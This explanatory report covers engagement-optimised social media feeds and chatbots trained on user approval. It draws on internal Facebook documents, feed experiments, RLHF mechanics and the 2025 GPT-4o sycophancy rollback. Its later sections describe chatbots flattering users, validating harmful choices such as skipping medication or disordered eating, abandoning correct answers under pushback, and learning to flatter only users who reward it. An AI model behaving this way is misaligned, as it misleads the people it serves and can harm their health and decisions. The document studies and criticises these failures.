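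In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described Facebook's scoring. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. According to the documents, the change also had a commercial reason, because users had been commenting and posting less.

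An invented example shows what these weights reward. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts.

| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Substantial comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 100 | 0 | 2 | 160 |
| Political insult | 20 | 10 | 8 | 310 |

The photograph would score much higher than the insult if only likes counted. But Facebook's weights give the insult almost twice the photograph's score, because an angry comment counts as much as a kind one.

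Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were adapting to the change by posting more outrage and sensationalism, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Some European parties told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

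Facebook staff proposed several remedies, including removing the extra weight the company gave to posts it expected people to reshare many times. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content about health and civic matters, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

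Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry emoji in stages. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that company data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were no less active. The harmful behaviour had apparently gained the company little, just as the simulated feed gained very few extra clicks by polarising its readers.

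Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before the company existed. One of its engineering executives said that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests of giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

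The case only partly supports the idea of "human-driven RL". Managers protected the metric after staff told them about its side effects, much as an optimiser would. But staff also noticed harms that no reward had recorded, and the company changed some of the weights in response, which a system trained only on the points could not have done.

The documents are good evidence of what staff believed and what managers decided, but much weaker evidence of how far the weights changed politics or users' feelings. The Polish estimate, for instance, came from one party's own staff, with no comparison to show what the party would have posted otherwise. Measuring the effect requires experiments that change people's feeds.

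### Courts and regulators

Internal documents have also become evidence in lawsuits. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design, including recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling and notifications. The cases below concern feeds and apps rather than chatbots, which raise different questions.

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had designed its products to keep young people using them and had misled the public about the dangers. Meta denied this. The complaint sets out what the states intend to prove, and the states selected the quotations in it from company documents.

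Juries reached verdicts in two state cases in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. claimed that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was largely about child sexual exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety, so it is less relevant to feeds.

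The companies said they would appeal the verdicts. An appeal court can overturn a verdict because of a legal error without deciding whether the product caused harm. The Los Angeles verdict does not settle the many similar claims by other people. The jury in that case had to decide whether the design was a substantial factor in harming one person, but did not have to estimate how often such harm occurs or determine whether the feeds used RL.

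In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being. The European Commission, which enforces this requirement, can therefore take action without proving that a feed injured a particular person. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, in both cases partly over addictive design and its effects on children.

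In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender and introduce effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the finding, and can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision. Only that decision can establish a breach and impose a fine, and TikTok can challenge it in court.

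An earlier case ended without a finding that TikTok had broken the law. Users of TikTok Lite, a version of the app, earned points for tasks such as watching videos and liking content, and could exchange the points for vouchers. After the European Commission opened proceedings, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the European Union, and the Commission made that commitment legally binding in August 2024.

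Company documents can matter a great deal in these cases because negligence and punitive damages depend partly on what a company knew and how it responded. But a memo showing that a manager wanted teenagers to spend more time in an app does not establish how much more time they spent as a result, or how much worse off they were.

### Reward Reports

A leak revealed Facebook's weights to outsiders more than three years after the change. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers record such choices from the start. A Reward Report sets out what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, which alternatives they considered and what evidence would show their assumptions were wrong. The developers update it as the system and its users change.

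A Reward Report differs from a *model card*, an established type of document that describes a trained model. A model card could record how accurately a feed predicts comments, but a Reward Report would also cover why comments should count for more than likes and how video makers or political parties might respond. The proposal applies to systems formally trained by RL and to supervised systems that companies retrain after release. For the 2018 change, Facebook might have used such a report to state in advance what level of misinformation among reshared posts would lead it to lower their weight.

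The proposers want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, and want outside auditors to be able to check them. Without these checks, a company could claim that its software maximises "satisfaction" when it maximises the time users spend on it. Even an accurate report would not measure the harm to users, but it would help researchers decide what to measure.

The paper includes example reports for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta; MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind; MovieLens, a film recommender; and Project Flow, which concerns traffic control. Volunteers are expected to add more. None of the examples covers a large commercial feed, and while they show that people can fill in the template, they don't show that platforms have adopted it. A Reward Report for YouTube's long-term ranking test would have to state how many days ahead the system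 counted engagement, a number that Ie and colleagues left out of their paper.

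## Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can test how a feed affects people by changing it for randomly chosen users and comparing them with users whose feed stays the same. A browser extension lets them do this without the social media company's help, by rearranging posts before they reach the screen. Most of the experiments below tested for effects on *affective polarization*, meaning hostility towards people in the opposing political party. Their results seem to conflict, but the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes.

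### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two feeds for 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. One was Twitter's own feed, which ranked tweets using predicted responses, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The other was reverse-chronological, showing the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each feed, and users rated them all in random order.

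The effects below are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves an average rating above about 58% of the others.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to political opponents in tweets | +0.24 |
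| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the site, but the same ranking chose political tweets that users wanted less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that a ranking can increase engagement while showing users content they say they want less. The gap was specific to politics, since users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall. They felt angrier reading it, but also a little happier.

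The comparison measures reactions to single tweets, which may not last. It also made people consider every tweet, when they would normally scroll past many.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

A much longer experiment found no significant change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

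These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the users' affective polarization, positions on political issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

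Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no significant effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, which Facebook's 2018 formula had rewarded heavily. The other cut exposure to like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third.

The researchers suggested that three months might be too short, or that other countries might differ. They also noted that the friends of people with a chronological feed still had algorithmic feeds, which could affect what those friends posted.

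A dispute later arose over the feed that Guess and colleagues had used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that, to limit false claims of voter fraud, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed during the experiment. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources had fallen by about 24%.

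Guess and colleagues reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout, the gap without them would have been about 22%, so they would explain only part of it. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the drop in views began only in November, and a surge of election rumours could have hidden a larger effect of the changes.

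Science published the critique together with an editorial and a response from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. The critique means that the results on attitudes come partly from a comparison with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's feed, but it does not show that the ordinary feed changes attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers preregister their experiments but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could improve its feed while researchers are studying it.

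### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X that changed the position of hostile political posts instead of replacing the whole ranking. The experiment took place in the summer before the 2024 US election, and Science published it in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it had at least four.

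The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension began rearranging posts after the third day. For one group it moved hostile posts down the feed, and for another it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
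|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The two treatments moved feelings in opposite directions, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect than either result alone. The size of the effect is less certain, because both intervals nearly reach zero and a 23% increase in exposure appeared to change feelings as much as a 91% decrease.

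The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey, so it was probably short-lived. Neither treatment significantly changed how long people used X or how often they posted, reposted or liked. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their feed, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers excluded people who saw almost no political posts, so the average user might be less affected.

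### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the platform's own ranking in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

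| Outcome, in SD | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

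Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

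Users who leave an algorithmic feed keep the accounts they followed while using it, which could also help explain why a chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes in the Meta experiment. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves reacted differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

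The change in which accounts users followed is the closest thing to a preference shift in these experiments, since users chose those accounts themselves. It does not show that the software had learned to change people in order to gain clicks. The effects on opinion seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, and they may be specific to X in 2023.

### Five alternative rankings

Most of these experiments removed something from the feed or turned the algorithm off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead tested five rankings meant to promote better content. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except for the 2,729 people in the control group.

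- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people would not expect of them.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
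- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. Part of this change came from people rating their own party lower, which not everyone would count as an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence, empathy for the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

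Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 points with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The effect is smaller than this comparison makes it sound, since a shift of 0.027 SD would move a person at the median past only about 1% of other people.

The polarization result could also be partly luck. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would still be about 40%. But a real effect is more plausible because the estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar with a different method.

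The rankings also reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations.

All these figures cover only desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Phone use would have diluted the effect on attitudes, so changing feeds on both desktop and phone might have a larger effect.

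### Why the results differ

The results on polarization and use are easier to compare side by side.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter's ranking instead of chronological order | About 20 tweets | Worse towards opponents by 0.17 SD | Not tested |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order instead of Meta's ranking | 3 months | No significant change | Fell substantially |
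| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer towards opponents | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking on or off | 7 weeks | No significant change | Rose when switched on |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller | Fell on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X |

Some of the conflict between findings comes from measuring different outcomes. A tweet can make someone think worse of their opponents for a minute without changing how they feel about the opposing party a month later. X's algorithm changed opinions on current events but not polarization, so an experiment that measured only polarization would have missed its political effect.

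Small effects are also easy to miss. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.027 SD. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but an effect of this size can still produce a non-significant result. When people switched X's algorithm on, the estimated effect on polarization was −0.004 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. That interval rules out a large effect, but not one as small as the effect of the five alternative rankings.

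One possible reason the chronological feed did not change attitudes in three months is that it changed many things at once. Facebook users saw less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other. Three months may also have been too short, but this is less likely because moving hostile posts had an effect within a week.

Effects that spread between users are harder to measure. If a few thousand people get a feed that no longer promotes outrage, a politician with millions of followers has no reason to write differently. If everyone got that feed, people might change what they post, as they apparently did after Facebook's 2018 change. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better at that scale. They may be right, but publishers could also learn to write posts that score well for compassion without being more constructive.

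Finally, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. It favours accounts that post often, and it contains posts written to do well under the algorithm. It also depends on whom users follow, which the algorithm influences. A small difference between the two feeds may therefore mean that the algorithm has affected both.

### What these experiments say about RL

None of these experiments compared a feed trained by RL with one trained in another way. Meta and YouTube have used RL in parts of their products, but the experiments did not show that RL produced the rankings they tested. Twitter's ranking in 2023 was described as a set of predictions about engagement, which can be made without RL. The experiments are therefore evidence about using engagement as a proxy and about the content that ranking promotes, whatever the learning method.

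These experiments also do not test the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed learned, which was to show people posts that opposed their views so that they would later click more on posts that matched them. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, and these did not significantly change engagement.

### Fewer notifications, more use

A test at Facebook suggests that the length of an experiment can determine which policy seems better. Five of the company's data scientists described it in a blog post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They sent some users only a few notifications, the ones they predicted users would rate highly in a survey. Use of Facebook fell at first, but over the year-long experiment it gradually recovered and ended higher than among people who received the usual number of notifications. The data scientists also reported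 that users were more satisfied.

In an invented example, sending fewer notifications lowers use by 3% in the first three months and by 1% in the next three, then raises it by 2% for the rest of the year. A company that tested the change for three months would reject it. A one-year test would show no overall gain, because the early losses cancel the later gains. The company would see the benefit only if it looked at the trend or counted later years. This is the same problem as a reward with too short a horizon, except that the horizon here is the length of the company's test.

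The company itself reported this result, and it gave the direction of the change but no sample size or effect size. The result is useful evidence that a policy's short-term and long-term effects can be opposite, but it does not show how often this happens. Higher use after a year does not show that users were better off, although their reported satisfaction was also higher.

In a related result from Instagram, Meta (2022) described a model that estimates how much difference a notification makes, instead of how likely the user is to tap it. The company sent far fewer notifications with this model and saw no decline in engagement, so many of its earlier notifications apparently didn't benefit the company either.

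### The costs and gains of other rewards

A feed can rank posts by what users say they want to see instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated such a *stated-preference* feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten that user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Tweets hostile to the other side remained about as common, and users' views of their opponents did not improve significantly.

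Milli and colleagues found a possible remedy. Users could rate each tweet only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, hostile content fell greatly and the share of tweets from the user's own side did not rise. The researchers had only 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A platform could choose from far more, which might include civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

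Platforms seldom have such ratings, so they would have to predict them from what users do, and those predictions can again depend on engagement. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* predicts how likely a person is to want a notification, partly from how many notifications of that type the person has clicked. If someone clicks on alerts out of habit and regrets it, the system could wrongly predict that they want those alerts. Regular surveys would help to correct such errors, and the video platform that trained its recommendations on satisfaction questions increased both satisfaction and watch time.

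Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings meant to improve relations between political groups. This objective differs from giving each user what they want, and the two conflicted in some cases.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience and time |
|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | Fell by 0.042 SD | No significant change in experience |
| *Add News* | Fell by 0.044 SD | Experience worse by 0.068 SD |
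| *Challenging Stereotypes* | No significant change | Experience worse by 0.064 SD |
| *Diverse Approval* | No significant change | Less time on X, no significant change on Facebook or Reddit |

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the best results of the four because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' reported experience. *Uprank Bridging* alone did not significantly reduce polarization, which suggests that moving toxic posts down may matter. But the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so this remains uncertain.

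*Add News* lowered polarization by a similar amount but made users' experience worse and did not significantly improve their knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people, or that the added posts displaced ones users valued.

The result for *Diverse Approval* is disappointing because approval across political groups is a popular proposal for replacing engagement. However, the experiment tested only one version of this proposal, in which a language model predicted what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. A system based on real votes from both groups might choose different posts.

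Stray and colleagues conclude that better rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The increase in time on X supports this, as does the lack of a significant loss when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down. But Facebook's loss of 0.37 minutes a day, or about 22 seconds, is slightly more than Kuaishou's new recommender would add for somebody who spends an hour a day in the app. Companies that launch new systems for gains of that size are unlikely to consider a similar loss negligible.

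## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which only selects posts, a chatbot writes its own replies, and its makers can train it on how people rate those replies. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of their ratings scores highly. A common side effect is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests.

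### From ratings to a policy

RL comes late in a chatbot's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model trained on a large body of text and teaches it to imitate good example answers. Then, in the RL stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People cannot rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers usually train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its developers adjust it until the scores fit the raters' choices, typically with this formula:

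probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When one answer scores 1 point higher than another, raters prefer it about 73% of the time, and when it scores 2 points higher, they prefer it about 88% of the time. In RL terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action and the score is the reward. If each score covers only one answer and not the rest of the conversation, the system is a bandit.

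Developers usually also subtract a penalty when the chatbot moves too far from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable for answers unlike those people rated. The strength of this penalty, β (beta), affects how far training magnifies a mild taste for flattery. In the best policy under the standard penalty:

odds of a flattering answer = odds before training × e^(score gap / β)

Suppose a chatbot flatters half the time before training, and raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time, which gives a score gap of about 0.41. After training with β = 1, the chatbot flatters 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it flatters 98% of the time, even though raters prefer the frank answer 40% of the time.

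### A good rating for a bad answer

In a hypothetical exchange, a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks whether that was sensible. One answer praises him for listening to his body. Another explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and suggests that he ring his doctor that day. He was hoping for reassurance, so he would give the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

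He rates the answer within seconds, but the damage to his arteries may take years to develop and never reaches the training data. He asked because he didn't know, so he is also badly placed to judge the answer. Approval is a better measure of an answer's quality when the user can check it immediately, as with a spreadsheet formula.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, says that the update was meant to improve the chatbot's default personality and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

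According to the second account, OpenAI already combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in how much user ratings count towards the reward can reverse which answer training favours. In an invented example, the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 1 point ahead. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. If ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. The two answers tie when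 ratings make up one-third.

The tests before launch gave mixed signals.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because of positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. They therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, which made them poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

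The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. Somebody who was actually ill could have received the same reply.

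OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try new models early. The first account added that the company would revise how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would measure satisfaction over a longer period, but satisfaction is still a proxy, since a user like the man who stopped his tablets might remain satisfied for years.

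### What the episode establishes about cause

The update as a whole probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic, since the change in behaviour followed the release and OpenAI responded by restoring the old model. The company's measures of approval looked good while the product got worse by OpenAI's own standards.

The evidence against the thumbs-up signal itself is weaker. OpenAI named it as one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the signal's effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with every change except the new signal and compare the two versions. Neither account reports such a test.

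The two accounts also do not measure harm to users. They show that a released product gave worse advice for several days, but not how many people acted on it or were worse off as a result.

The launch also fits Gilbert and colleagues' idea of human-driven RL. Managers kept a change because the chosen measure had gone up, even though some of their staff had doubts.

### How flattery affects judgement

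In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophantic answers affect people in a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants gave ratings on 7-point scales.

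| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise, so a company that trained on their ratings would reward those answers.

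The comparison makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference in how right people felt is therefore between praise and condemnation. The same difference could appear if praise made people more sure of themselves, or if criticism made them less sure and praise did nothing. The experiment also measured what people intended just after the chat, not whether they later apologised.

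In March 2026, Science published a version of the study with the same main findings. According to The Decoder, it had 2,405 participants in three experiments, about 800 more than the preprint. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective, so they may not have noticed the sycophancy.

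Some of the same researchers later ran experiments with a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report that in a study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This makes it more likely that part of the original effect came from the critical chatbot, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blame is different from willingness to apologise.

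Results can also look different when the comparison is with people who don't use a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

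The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. It still moved choices away from people's initial leanings and brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It apparently supplied enough new information to outweigh its bias, since people also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot did not have this benefit, but it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

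These results suggest that even when a chatbot's advice is useful overall, flattery makes it less useful than advice from a franker chatbot that knows just as much. Most of the 30 decisions had little to do with people's relationships or self-image, though, and a chatbot can contribute more facts to an investment problem than to a quarrel it has heard about from one side.

### Which answers people prefer

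Training a chatbot on user approval can reward flattery only to the extent that people like being flattered. Experiments have reached seemingly conflicting results on how much people like it because they compared different chatbots.

| Experiment | Chatbots compared | Users' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic and condemning | Sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
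| Naveed and Fain | Default, two sycophantic versions and one that put accuracy first | The accuracy-first version satisfied users least; the others did not differ significantly |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default and more sycophantic | Default, for usefulness and enjoyment |

The third row comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which had 200 people discuss policy questions with a chatbot and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. The accuracy-first version was far better at sticking to correct answers under pressure, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

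People seem to like being agreed with, but there is little sign that they want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give, which may help explain why users complained about the April update. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the present level of sycophancy, but less reason to increase it. However, the experiments measure average preferences. A chatbot that can adapt to each user could flatter only those who reward it, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to do with simulated users.

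### Whether current models flatter less

Anthropic has reported a clear improvement. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

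Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back, and had Claude produce two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the answers against the company's written principles. This replaces the user's approval with another proxy, but one that doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear.

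To test the new training, Anthropic gave new models the start of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models. The company also designed the test and used its own model as the judge.

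Other measurements suggest that the problem remains common. Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on standard sets of questions.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None (default) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Instructions alone raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points, so the default model often gave up correct answers it could have kept. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

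Together, these results show a fall at one company and no general rise, but they do not establish an industry-wide fall. The percentages are also not comparable, because Anthropic's 9% is a share of real conversations, most of which may not have invited flattery, while the 71.7% comes from questions written to elicit agreement.

### Health advice and emotional support

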